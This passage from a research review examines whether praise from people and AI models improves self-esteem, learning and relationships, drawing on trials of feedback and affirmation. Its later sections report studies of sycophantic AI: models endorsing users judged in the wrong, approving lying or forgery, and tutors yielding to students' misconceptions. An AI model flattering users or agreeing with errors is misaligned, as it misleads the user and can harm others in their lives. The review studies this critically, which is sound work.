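Evidence on whether months of praise from an AI assistant raise trait self-esteem is much harder to find. A useful trial would randomly assign people to an assistant that praises freely, an equally helpful one that praises little, or no assistant. It would measure trait self-esteem and narcissism before the trial and some months after it. Another group could receive the same praise but believe a person wrote it. If sociometer theory is right, that group's self-esteem should rise the most. If people mainly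 want a competent judge, the supposed author should matter little as long as they think the person and the AI are equally expert.

An assistant could also raise self-esteem without praising anyone. If it helps a lonely user write to an old friend and the friend writes back, the user has gained some real acceptance. Sociometer theory gives more reason to expect a lasting gain in self-esteem from the friend's reply than from many compliments from the assistant.

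### How much a rise would be worth

If an assistant's words did raise self-esteem, we could roughly estimate the benefit by multiplying the rise by the prospective effect, as before. Programmes for adults raise self-esteem by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, and the effect on school achievement is .08, so achievement would rise by about 0.38 × .08 = 0.03 standard deviations, or less than half a point on the exam in the earlier example. The effect on depression is −.16, so depression would fall by about 0.06 standard deviations.

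| Rise in self-esteem | Gain in school achievement | Reduction in depression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (average of all programmes) | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| 0.29 (after allowing for missing studies) | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| 0.20 (compared with a placebo) | 0.016 | 0.032 |

A trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. Few psychologists could run a trial that large, but a company with millions of users could.

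These figures depend on three assumptions. The first is that the prospective effects are entirely causal. If the effect on depression is −.03, as Orth and colleagues found when they compared each person with their own average, a 0.38 rise in self-esteem reduces depression by only 0.01.

The second is that the rise lasts. With the same 70 per cent carry-over between exams as before, a permanent rise of 0.38 would eventually add 0.10 standard deviations, or 1.5 exam points. If half of the remaining rise fades between one exam and the next, the gain peaks at about half a point and then shrinks.

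The third assumption is that self-esteem raised by a programme or an assistant works like self-esteem that people already had. Someone who has thought well of herself for years may also have friends and skills that sustain this opinion. A student who has gained only an assistant's praise has no such support when an essay gets a poor mark. But people who start with very low self-esteem may benefit more from a rise than the average figures suggest.

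Even with all three assumptions, 0.38 is a high estimate for an assistant that only gives compliments, because it comes from therapy, support groups and other organised programmes. If praise raised trait self-esteem by 0.05, school achievement would rise by 0.004 standard deviations, or about a sixteenth of an exam point.

In the trials of therapy for depression, self-esteem rose by 0.63 standard deviations. By the same arithmetic, that rise would reduce later depression by about 0.10 standard deviations, but depression actually fell by 0.95. The two depression figures aren't strictly comparable, because the trials measured depression at the end of treatment, while the 0.10 is a prediction for some time later. But the difference is so large that higher self-esteem probably accounts for only a small part of the fall in depression.

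## Does affirmation improve performance?

If the estimates above are roughly right, an assistant's praise could do little to improve a student's marks by raising her self-esteem. But a message can change how hard she works, or what she works on, without changing what she thinks of herself. A more direct test is to send students encouraging messages and then look at their exam results.

### Reassuring students who are failing

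Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues (2007), in *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students*, ran that test in a large psychology class. They invited students who had scored a C, D or F on the first exam. Ninety joined, and 86 stayed to the end of the semester. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups and sent everyone a weekly email with a review question for six weeks. One group got only the question. The second also got messages telling them to take responsibility for their marks, and the third got messages about self-esteem instead. The first self-esteem message said that students often lose confidence after a test, mentioned research in which students with high self-esteem got better grades, and ended with "Hold your head—and your self-esteem—high."

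The D and F students in the self-esteem group averaged 57 per cent on the first exam and 38 per cent on the final. D and F students in the other two groups scored about the same on both exams, and C students did slightly worse on the final whichever emails they got.

This is the closest precedent for an assistant that reassures a struggling student. Students received the messages in writing every week, alongside study help that was the same for everyone. The team collected the data before the 2003 review came out and expected the messages to help, so a wish to discredit self-esteem programmes doesn't explain the result, even though Baumeister is one of the four authors. Their explanation afterwards is that a weak student can protect her self-esteem by caring less about her marks, and so study less, but they didn't measure how much anyone studied.

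The evidence is limited, though. Each group had only about 15 D and F students, so five students who each fell by 40 points would account for most of the average fall of 19 points. The emails may have made those five give up, or chance may have put more students who were about to give up into that group. The key test, of whether the change in marks depended on both the type of email and the first grade, gave p = .05, which means that a pattern at least this strong would turn up about one time in twenty if the emails made no difference. The reported statistic (F = 3.10) works out at p = .051, just above the usual threshold of .05.

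It is also unclear whether the emails raised anybody's self-esteem. In the last email, students rated two statements about how good they felt about themselves, from 1 to 5. The self-esteem group averaged 4.3 and the group with only review questions averaged 3.9, not a significant difference. Seventeen students didn't answer. Most of those who did in the self-esteem group gave the highest possible rating, so the scale had little room to show a rise. The self-esteem emails did significantly raise students' sense of control over their marks, even though that was the purpose of the other messages. If the emails did harm, they may have done it by making students complacent about the exam, whether or not they raised self-esteem.

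Forsyth and colleagues write that they could not ethically repeat the experiment without removing the risk they had found. But 15 students are too few to establish a risk, and without a repeat nobody will learn whether it exists. A large benefit does look unlikely, and a much larger body of research supports that conclusion. Valentine, DuBois and Cooper, whose meta-analysis supplied Orth and Robins's figure for school achievement, concluded that their evidence did not support interventions "aimed solely at improving students' views of themselves".

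None of the emails Forsyth and colleagues describe mentioned the student's own work. The emails presented self-esteem as a way to get better marks, and a student who believes that may think she has already done something useful by feeling confident. An AI assistant can read the work and comment on it, so the effect of its praise may depend on what it praises.

### Praise for ability and praise for effort

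Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, tested two kinds of praise on 128 American fifth-graders, aged 10 to 12. Each child worked on ten puzzles from a standard reasoning test. The experimenter then told every child that they had done very well and had solved at least 80 per cent of the puzzles they answered. Some children also heard "You must be smart at these problems", others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and a control group heard neither.

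The children then said whether they preferred puzzles they could do well on or puzzles they would learn from. Next they tried ten much harder puzzles, and the experimenter told all of them that they had done a lot worse. Finally they did ten more puzzles that were as hard as the first set.

| What the child heard | Preferred puzzles they could do well on | Change in score from first to last set (out of 10) |
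|---|---|---|
| "You must be smart" | 67% | −0.92 |
| Neither sentence | about half | +0.13 |
| "You must have worked hard" | 8% | +1.21 |

The two praised groups ended up about 1.3 standard deviations apart, a very large effect for one sentence of praise. Mueller and Dweck think that praise for ability teaches children to judge their ability by their results, so a girl who is told she is smart for getting eight puzzles right will conclude that she is less smart when she gets two right. Consistent with this, after the hard puzzles, children praised for ability blamed a lack of ability more than those praised for effort, who were more likely to blame not having worked hard enough. Before any failure, the type of praise affected what children chose. But in a second study, where 51 children answered the questions straight after succeeding, it made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed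 the puzzles or wanted to continue.

Both kinds of praise were inflated. The experimenter told the children they had got at least 80 per cent right, but on average they had solved about 5 of the first ten puzzles, or two-thirds of those they attempted. The children who heard the second kind of praise improved even though it was undeserved.

Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat the result. Li and Bates (2019), in *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, tested 624 Chinese children in three studies. The first copied the original closely. Children praised for effort did better after failure, but the difference was barely significant (p = .049), and the type of praise affected none of the eight measures of motivation and blame. A preprint of the same work, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, reports a difference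 in scores of 0.24 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the original. The second and third studies found no effect.

In that first study, the opening puzzles were so easy that the typical child got all ten right, so the praise was mostly deserved. That might explain a weaker effect if praise for ability does harm mainly when a child hasn't earned it, but the later studies opened with harder puzzles and still found no effect.

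*The effects of praise for effort versus praise for intelligence* (2019) also followed the original procedure, with 108 Dutch vocational students whose average age was 17. Students reacted the same way whether they were praised for intelligence or for effort. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of half a standard deviation, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 1.3 standard deviations.

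The choice between "you're smart" and "you worked hard" therefore probably makes little difference to how well people perform. There is still a reason to avoid person praise, because in Brummelman's computer game it made children feel more ashamed when they lost.

### Feedback that makes people do worse

Praise is one kind of feedback. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, defines a feedback intervention as giving people information about how they performed a task. It pooled 607 effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. That is more than chance would produce if feedback always helped, and whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain the difference.

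Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback works less well the closer it brings attention to the self. Feedback can direct attention to the details of the task, to how hard one is trying, or to oneself. Suppose a student has used the wrong formula in a statistics exercise. The comment "you divided by the wrong number in step two" makes her look at step two. "You're below the class average" and "you're a natural at this" both make her think about what sort of person she is instead of step two.

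Their figures fit this. Feedback that included praise improved performance by 0.09, against 0.34 for feedback without it. Feedback that strongly threatened people's self-esteem improved it by 0.08, against 0.47 when there was little threat. Both praise and threats to self-esteem therefore seem to weaken feedback. However, these comparisons are between different studies, and the researchers who used praise may also have used harder tasks or given less information. Kluger and DeNisi also couldn't observe where people's attention went.

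*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) found a similar average effect of 0.48 across 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants. The amount of information in the feedback mattered most. Simple reward or punishment had an effect of 0.24, and correction 0.46. Feedback that also covered how the student had approached the task and how to check her own work had an effect of 0.99. Feedback improved knowledge and physical skills more than motivation, which counts against the idea that its main use is to encourage people. The effect of very detailed feedback is probably smaller than 0.99 in an ordinary classroom, since researchers who prepare such feedback may also design better lessons around it.

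The systematic review *Effects of Feedback on Students’ Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* includes three experiments that separate praise from information more cleanly, by comparing praise alone with praise plus information about the movement. Pupils who got both learned cup stacking better in one experiment and overhand throwing better in another, while the third found no difference. So a teacher who only praises should probably add information. For an AI assistant that already gives detailed corrections, it would be more useful to compare information alone with information plus praise.

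### Writing about one's values

Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues ran the first well-known school trials of the self-affirmation exercise and published them in 2006 as *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap*. About 240 American seventh-graders, roughly half of them Black, wrote for about 15 minutes in class. A randomly chosen group wrote about why the values they cared about most, such as friendship or music, mattered to them. The others wrote about why a value they didn't care much about might matter to somebody else. Black pupils who wrote about their own values finished the term about 0.3 of a grade point higher than Black pupils who didn't, which closed about 40 per cent of the gap with white pupils. The exercise did not change white pupils' marks.

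Cohen and colleagues argue that a Black pupil may worry that a bad mark will confirm a stereotype about Black people, and that this worry interferes with her work. Writing about friendship reminds her that her worth doesn't depend on the mark. A small gain can then grow, because a better mark leaves her less worried before the next test. On this account, the exercise helps by removing a threat, whether or not it improves her mood, so it would do little for a pupil who doesn't feel threatened.

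The larger trials have been disappointing. In 2016, Borman, Grigg and Hanselman reported that the exercise helped minority pupils at 11 middle schools in Madison, Wisconsin, but by less than in earlier trials. Hanselman and colleagues repeated the trial with new pupils in the same district, using the same procedures, and reported no effect in 2017. Their estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.10 standard deviations. They tested the usual explanations for why the exercise works in some places and not others, but none accounted for the difference between the two trials.

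*A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Values Affirmation on Academic Achievement* (Wu, Spreckelsen and Cohen, 2021) found an average effect of 0.15 for students who faced a threat of this kind and almost zero for everyone else. An effect of 0.15 would be worthwhile for a few short writing tasks, though the failure in Madison shows that a school can't count on it. The finding supports having an AI assistant invite an anxious student to write about what matters to her before an exam, but most users asking for help with an essay don't face such a threat.

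### Criticism with high expectations

A pupil can also distrust the person who marks her work. A Black pupil whose essay comes back covered in a white teacher's criticism may wonder whether the problem is the essay or the teacher's prejudice. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), David Yeager and colleagues tried to remove that doubt with one sentence. In their first study, 44 seventh-graders wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their teachers criticised it as they normally would. The researchers then attached a note in the teacher's handwriting. In half the notes, the teacher explained that the comments were there to give the pupil feedback. In the other half, the teacher professed "very high expectations" and added, "I know that you can reach them".

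Among Black pupils, 72 per cent of those who got the high-expectations note handed in a revised essay, compared with 17 per cent of those who got the plain note. Among white pupils, the figures were 87 and 62 per cent, a difference that was not significant. In a second study every pupil had to revise, and Black pupils who got the high-expectations note wrote better second drafts.

There were only about 11 Black pupils in each group, so the increase from 17 to 72 per cent amounts to roughly six children. But an earlier experiment with university students gives the result some support. Cohen, Steele and Ross reported in *The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999) that criticism motivated Black students more when it came with high standards and an assurance of their ability than when it was softened with praise for their performance.

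The note and Forsyth's emails were both reassuring, but they differed in ways that may explain why one would help and the other not. The note came with specific criticism and gave the pupil a reason to act on it. The emails came with a review question but no comments on the student's exam, and they encouraged her to feel confident whatever her mark was. An assistant would be writing the note to everyone, whereas the teacher knew the pupil. Users may also need it less if they don't suspect the assistant of prejudice.

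### Trials with AI tutors and assistants

It is hard to find trials that vary only how much an AI tutor praises students and then measure what they learned. The closest ones vary how readily the AI agrees with people or how it responds to their mistakes.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, and many of their guesses were mistaken. One chatbot tended to go along with such mistakes and the other corrected them. Students achieved 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5 per cent with the agreeable one, a result not statistically different from zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, and 71 per cent noticed no difference in how agreeable the chatbots were.

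The experiment had a small sample and measured how well students did with help, not what they could do alone afterwards. It provides evidence against agreeing with errors but little evidence about praise. In one of the paper's examples, the correcting chatbot begins with "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions", so at least some of the good results involved both praise and correction.

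Talking to a flattering assistant can improve people's answers. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults problems such as estimating a tax bill or forecasting a company's earnings. Before some of these decisions, people talked to a chatbot that flattered them and gave 63 per cent more arguments for the answer they were leaning towards than against it. On problems with a correct answer, they were still 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than when they decided without a chatbot. The facts in the conversation seem to have helped, but the flattery doesn't seem to have, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that it made critical information easier to accept. That counts against the common argument that people need praise before they can take criticism. But the participants were deciding about lotteries and taxes, and someone discussing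 their own novel may need more tact.

The danger in tutoring is that a model abandons a correct explanation when the student objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested two models from late 2025 for this and found that they gave in to the student's misconception in 14.1 per cent of 4,529 replies. One of the two judges found no sycophancy in one model's replies, so the rate depends heavily on the judge. The study did not test whether students went on to believe the errors.

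*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports the most encouraging result on learning, from an AI tutor that stepped in after each error and asked questions until the student reached the right answer. These students learned more of the skills they practised, and they were more interested and less frustrated. They also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may explain some of the gain. In an earlier test, adding an AI explanation of each student's own errors to a generic explanation produced no detectable gain, and neither type of explanation was reliably better than just showing the correct answer. These results qualify the meta-analyses, because more information made no detectable difference until students had to use it.

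Feeling encouraged is a poor guide to whether a method works. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026), students found layered AI feedback more encouraging than direct feedback and put in more mental effort with it, but direct feedback led to larger gains. The study used simple tasks and had no delayed test, so layered feedback could still be better for harder material or in the long run.

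Gains made with an AI tutor may also disappear when students stop using it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial in which 459 tenth-graders wrote essays in English as a foreign language. AI feedback improved their revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, but they did not do significantly better on a new task. In a trial with programming students, almost all the benefits vanished once the researchers withdrew the feedback. Many students may ignore feedback altogether. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), offering AI feedback did not significantly raise test scores. Learners who were more likely to use it did score higher, but they may also have been more motivated.

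A trial could isolate the effect of praise by having the same AI tutor give every student the same corrections. The tutor would add person praise for one group, praise of specific steps for another, a statement of high expectations for a third, and nothing for a fourth. A month later, all the students would take a test without the tutor. Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts that the students who got person praise would do worst. If they did as well as the rest, there would be little reason to remove compliments to improve learning, although compliments might still do harm in other ways.

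### What helps a student do better

The messages that most clearly improve performance tell people what to change and get them to change it. They can do this without raising anyone's self-esteem. Self-esteem may rise later, as it did among the Norwegian children who did well at school. Encouragement seems most useful when it keeps someone working on a problem they would otherwise drop, as the high-expectations note may have done.

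Suppose a student who has just failed a statistics test asks an assistant for help. "Don't let one test define you, you're clearly bright" resembles the emails and the praise for ability, and there is no good evidence that it will improve her next mark. The assistant could instead write, "You chose the right test in question 3, but you used the wrong standard deviation. Which one does the formula ask for?" If she works it out, she will have learned something that will help in the retake, and she will have a better reason to feel confident than a compliment would give her.

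The second reply also praises her for choosing the right test, so she knows she can leave that part alone. Praise informs people only if it depends on what they did. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) analysed AI feedback on 35 pieces of student work. Every model included general praise every time, so a student couldn't tell from that praise whether her work was any good.

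## Does affirmation improve relationships?

A student who gets undeserved praise for an essay usually finds out when the mark arrives, but if an assistant wrongly tells a man he was right to shout at his sister, he may never find out. His sister isn't in the conversation, and if the reply satisfies him, he may not ask her. The reply can also harm her even if it helps him, because what he does next affects her too.

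Higher self-esteem probably improves relationships only a little, because its estimated effect on them is as small as its effect on school achievement. Affirmation could have a larger effect, good or bad, by making people feel supported or by changing how they see a quarrel.

### Cheering up a friend

In 2014, Denise Marigold of Renison University College and her colleagues published research on how people with low self-esteem respond when friends comfort them. The University of Waterloo's *Not everyone wants cheering up, new study suggests* describes the two kinds of comfort they compared. If someone has just failed to get a job, a friend using "positive reframing" tells him that something better will come along, while a friend using "negative validation" tells him that it's a miserable thing to happen and that anybody would be upset.

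People with low self-esteem usually preferred negative validation and often rejected the reframing. The researchers found no evidence that reframing helped them. After trying to cheer somebody up, the friends often felt worse about themselves and thought the conversation had gone badly.

Marigold's explanation is that people with low self-esteem want those close to them to see them as they see themselves, as Swann's self-verification theory predicts. But the findings mostly show which comfort people welcome, not whether it leaves them better off a month later. Negative validation also combines validating people's feelings with telling them that their actions were reasonable, and a friend can validate feelings without endorsing actions.

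People with low self-esteem can also be hard to support because they don't ask openly. Researchers writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, explain that fear of rejection leads them to show that something is wrong without saying what it is. Partners find this frustrating and may withdraw, which is the rejection the person feared. Asking an assistant may be easier because it doesn't get frustrated and the user has to type out the problem to get an answer, but the partner still doesn't know what is wrong.

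### Going over a problem again and again

Sympathy can also go on too long. Psychologists call it co-rumination when two people discuss personal problems excessively, returning to the same problem, speculating about it and dwelling on how bad it feels. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* gives the example of friends who analyze a girl's fight with her boyfriend from every angle.

Teenagers who co-ruminate tend to have closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety, both at the time and later, according to research summarised in *Problem Talk in Adolescence*. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* cites evidence that co-rumination can also increase these symptoms in the best friend, but stresses that the effects differ a lot between teenagers.

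The direction of cause is uncertain, because a girl who is becoming depressed has more to talk about. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* followed pairs of best friends and found that support predicted a relative increase in depressive symptoms among pairs who already had more of them, and a relative decrease among pairs who had few. This pattern would fit either direction. The researchers speculate that the more depressed pairs were co-ruminating.

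Other results are more favourable. In a representative sample of adults, *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* found that people who co-ruminated more were less lonely and had better relationships. They were also more anxious, but no more depressed or stressed. The survey was done at a single point in time, so people with good relationships may just have more chances to talk. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* reports that social anxiety was less closely tied to depression in young adolescents who co-ruminated more. Longitudinal studies cited in *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* suggest that co-rumination and friendship quality increase each other.

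An assistant will discuss a fight with a boyfriend for as long as the user wants. If co-rumination affects people the same way with an assistant as with a friend, the user may become more anxious without gaining a closer friendship.

### How often AI models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured how readily 11 models endorse users with three sets of messages: 3,027 open requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions. Another model judged whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned. The endorsement rate is

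$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that approve}}{\text{replies that approve} + \text{replies that disapprove}}$$

On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, while the models averaged about 87 per cent, a gap of 48 percentage points. The models thus endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The well-known figure of "49% more often" therefore seems to be a gap in percentage points across the datasets rather than a relative increase.

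The formula leaves out replies without a clear verdict, which were the majority. The typical model gave a verdict on only about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Models endorsed the harmful actions, such as lying and forging signatures, in 47 per cent of their verdicts but only roughly one in ten of all replies to those statements, which is still a lot.

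The researchers chose Reddit posts in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the user in 51 per cent of them on average. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a range from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen. The models seldom wrote "you are right". In an example from Stanford University (2026), a man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model attributed this to a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

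Strangers on Reddit may be a harsh standard. In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the study's methods and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues agreed in their response that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had also checked the Reddit verdicts against the judgments of paid online workers, with similar results. But a user's friends would probably be more lenient than either group, so the gap between models and friends may be smaller than the gap between models and strangers.

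#### Newer models

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used a test that depends less on who was really at fault. They gave four newer models 1,000 conflicts, each told once by each party, and made the models decide whether the writer was at fault or not. They counted how often a model cleared both parties. They ran the test in the public apps and through the developer interface, which most researchers use.

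| Model | Cleared both parties, public app | Cleared both parties, developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Three of the four took the user's side more often in the app than through the developer interface, so research that uses the interface may understate what ordinary users see. One weakness of the test is that a model that rates neither person as much at fault has to clear both. Klem and Peters also had a model rate longer replies for softened criticism and similar behaviour, but it often disagreed with human raters. It rated 52 per cent of replies as accepting the user's account uncritically, while two people who agreed with each other put the figure at 30 per cent.

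Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked the company's assistant, Claude, what they should do. An automatic grader rated Claude as sycophantic in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. In those, Claude sometimes declared the other person in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Users argued back more often about relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where users argued back, compared with 9 per cent where they didn't.

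Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, but other things changed between the two models, so the training may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic also used one of its own models to do the grading. Anthropic's 25 per cent can't be compared with the 51 per cent on Reddit, because people who ask Claude about a relationship haven't necessarily done anything wrong.

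Models also differ in how they respond to someone who is upset. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested how six commercial models respond to people who want approval for a premature decision. Unlike the other five, Claude Opus became more cautious when the user was distressed. It told one user that just saying "good choice" would not be respectful, and asked whether they wanted to go somewhere new or only to escape where they were.

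The industry as a whole shows little sign of changing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 102 models the opening messages from their experiment on financial and social decisions. Every model gave more arguments for the choice a user was leaning towards than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024 in a sample that included models from September 2026.

### What endorsement does to a quarrel

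Cheng and colleagues tested how endorsement affects people in three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

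In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving someone out of an event, and discussed it with an AI system for eight rounds. The system either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower participants whose behaviour was endorsed scored than the others.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
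|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already have firm opinions about their own quarrels. Based on the percentages, average willingness to repair in the live chat was about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after endorsement, so endorsed participants were still slightly more willing than unwilling to make amends.

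These are mostly stated intentions, recorded right after one conversation. The closest thing to behaviour is the letters participants wrote to the other person. Half of the endorsed participants apologised or admitted fault in them, compared with 75 per cent of the rest. The difference is large, but the researchers had not planned this analysis. The article mentions letters only for the imagined disputes, where there was nobody to send them to.

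Endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Another possible reason is that the system did not suggest apologizing. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live chat with an endorsing system modelled on the original. They instructed it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action unless the user asked. If the original system had the same instruction, some of the lost willingness to repair may come from the lack of such suggestions.

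#### Tone, source and warnings

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. Participants read an endorsing or disapproving reply, written in either a warm, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. In both styles, the verdict made a large difference to how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship. Tone had no significant effect on either outcome, and it didn't significantly change the effect of endorsement.

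So a reply can be kind about a quarrel without making the user less willing to apologise, as long as it doesn't approve of bad behaviour. Chi and colleagues similarly found that how much a reply soothes is almost unrelated to how much it endorses. But with about 200 people in each of the four combinations, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between warm and cool endorsement. Developers may also find it hard to separate warmth from endorsement. Klem and Peters cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic.

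Whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to these judgments, even though they trusted the AI less. This is some of the best evidence that an assistant's words can affect people as a person's words do, but it concerns opinions about a dispute, so sociometer theory could still be right that self-esteem depends on who is speaking.

Warnings did little to protect people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues showed some of their 2,610 participants a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These participants trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw no banner, but they felt about as right and were about as willing to make amends. The banner could still have made people feel slightly less right, by up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

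### What happens without endorsement or criticism?

Cheng and colleagues compared the effects of endorsement and disapproval from an AI. They didn't include a neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also had no group that skipped the conversation, and Conlon and Schwardmann object that the comparison therefore can't show how talking to an AI affects people who would otherwise have decided alone.

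Suppose someone who talked to nobody would rate herself 4.7 for being in the right. If endorsement raises that rating to 5.2 and disapproval lowers it to 4.2, the gap is one point, as in the live-chat experiment, but endorsement accounts for only half of it. The experiment is equally consistent with endorsement accounting for almost all of the gap or almost none.

Affirmation has shown less effect in research that compares it with neutral replies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which 1,099 people considered conflicts after talking to either an affirming or a neutral AI. The affirming AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng co-wrote the paper, so hostility to the earlier result doesn't explain this one. But the study measured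 different things from the earlier experiments, and if people take neutral replies as approval, both groups may have felt endorsed.

Conlon and Schwardmann included a comparison group who decided without a chatbot. After talking to an ordinary chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who used no chatbot, even though the chatbot mostly argued for the choice they already favoured. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed nearly all of this benefit but did not push people further apart than using no chatbot. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart. Some of the tasks involved sharing money with others, but none involved a quarrel with a loved one, where people may care much more about being right.

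#### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran the study of 1,099 people, also ran the longest of these experiments. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, often something unwise they were considering, such as ending a friendship.

At the end of the study, people with the affirming AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.20). They spent just as much time with others and felt no less understood by them. The neutral group felt clearly better understood by other people than by their AI, but the affirming group felt almost equally understood by both. The researchers think this made ordinary conversations seem less satisfying.

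A shorter experiment by the same team supports this explanation. After a single conversation with the affirming AI, people expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). That feeling may be a relief to both people if it stops someone from repeating a complaint a friend has already heard many times, but it may harm a marriage if it stops her from telling her husband what is wrong.

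These effects are small, and the researchers classed the result on social satisfaction as exploratory. The trial also gives little support to the idea that affirmation improves relationships by making people think better of themselves. When participants compared themselves with the average person or with people they knew, those who used the affirming AI did not rate themselves significantly more favourably than those who used the neutral one.

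### When feeling more in the right is an improvement

Cheng and colleagues treat greater confidence in being right and less willingness to repair the relationship as harms. This is reasonable for the imagined disputes, because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chat, nobody knew who was at fault. A follow-up by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues used the same outcomes and asked people whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change aspects of themselves. A woman whose partner shouts at her whenever she sees her friends may say yes to all three and be wrong each time. If an assistant persuades her that she did nothing wrong, her new answers will count as harm even though she is better off.

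People with low self-esteem may wrongly blame themselves more often than others do, so they would have more to gain from endorsement when they are in the right. Confidence can help people act on the judgment that they are not at fault. Baumeister and colleagues found that people with high self-esteem are more willing to leave an unhappy relationship. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of endorsement held across the personality traits they measured, but they do not report whether people with low self-esteem reacted differently.

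None of this justifies always taking the user's side. If only one of two people is at fault and both ask the same assistant, an assistant that always agrees with the user will be wrong about one of them. It will also give both of them a reason to wait for the other to apologise. An assistant that always disapproved of the user would be wrong just as often, and would be more dangerous for someone whose partner is abusive.

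A trial of whether an assistant helps would have to recruit both people in each conflict and have independent judges read both accounts. Each person would then discuss the conflict with an endorsing, a neutral or a questioning assistant, or with none. A good assistant should make people who were at fault more willing to apologise and people who were wrongly blamed less willing. A month later, the researchers would ask both people how the relationship was going, because the person who used the assistant can't speak for the other.

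An assistant usually hears only one side of a conflict, but it can ask about the other. To the man who shouted at his sister, it could write, "That sounds like a horrible evening. What do you think she would say happened?" If he says he had been drinking and she asked him to leave, he probably owes her an apology. But if he says she had been hitting his son, he needs help protecting the boy, and asking him to see her side would be a mistake.

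## Does affirmation improve wellbeing?

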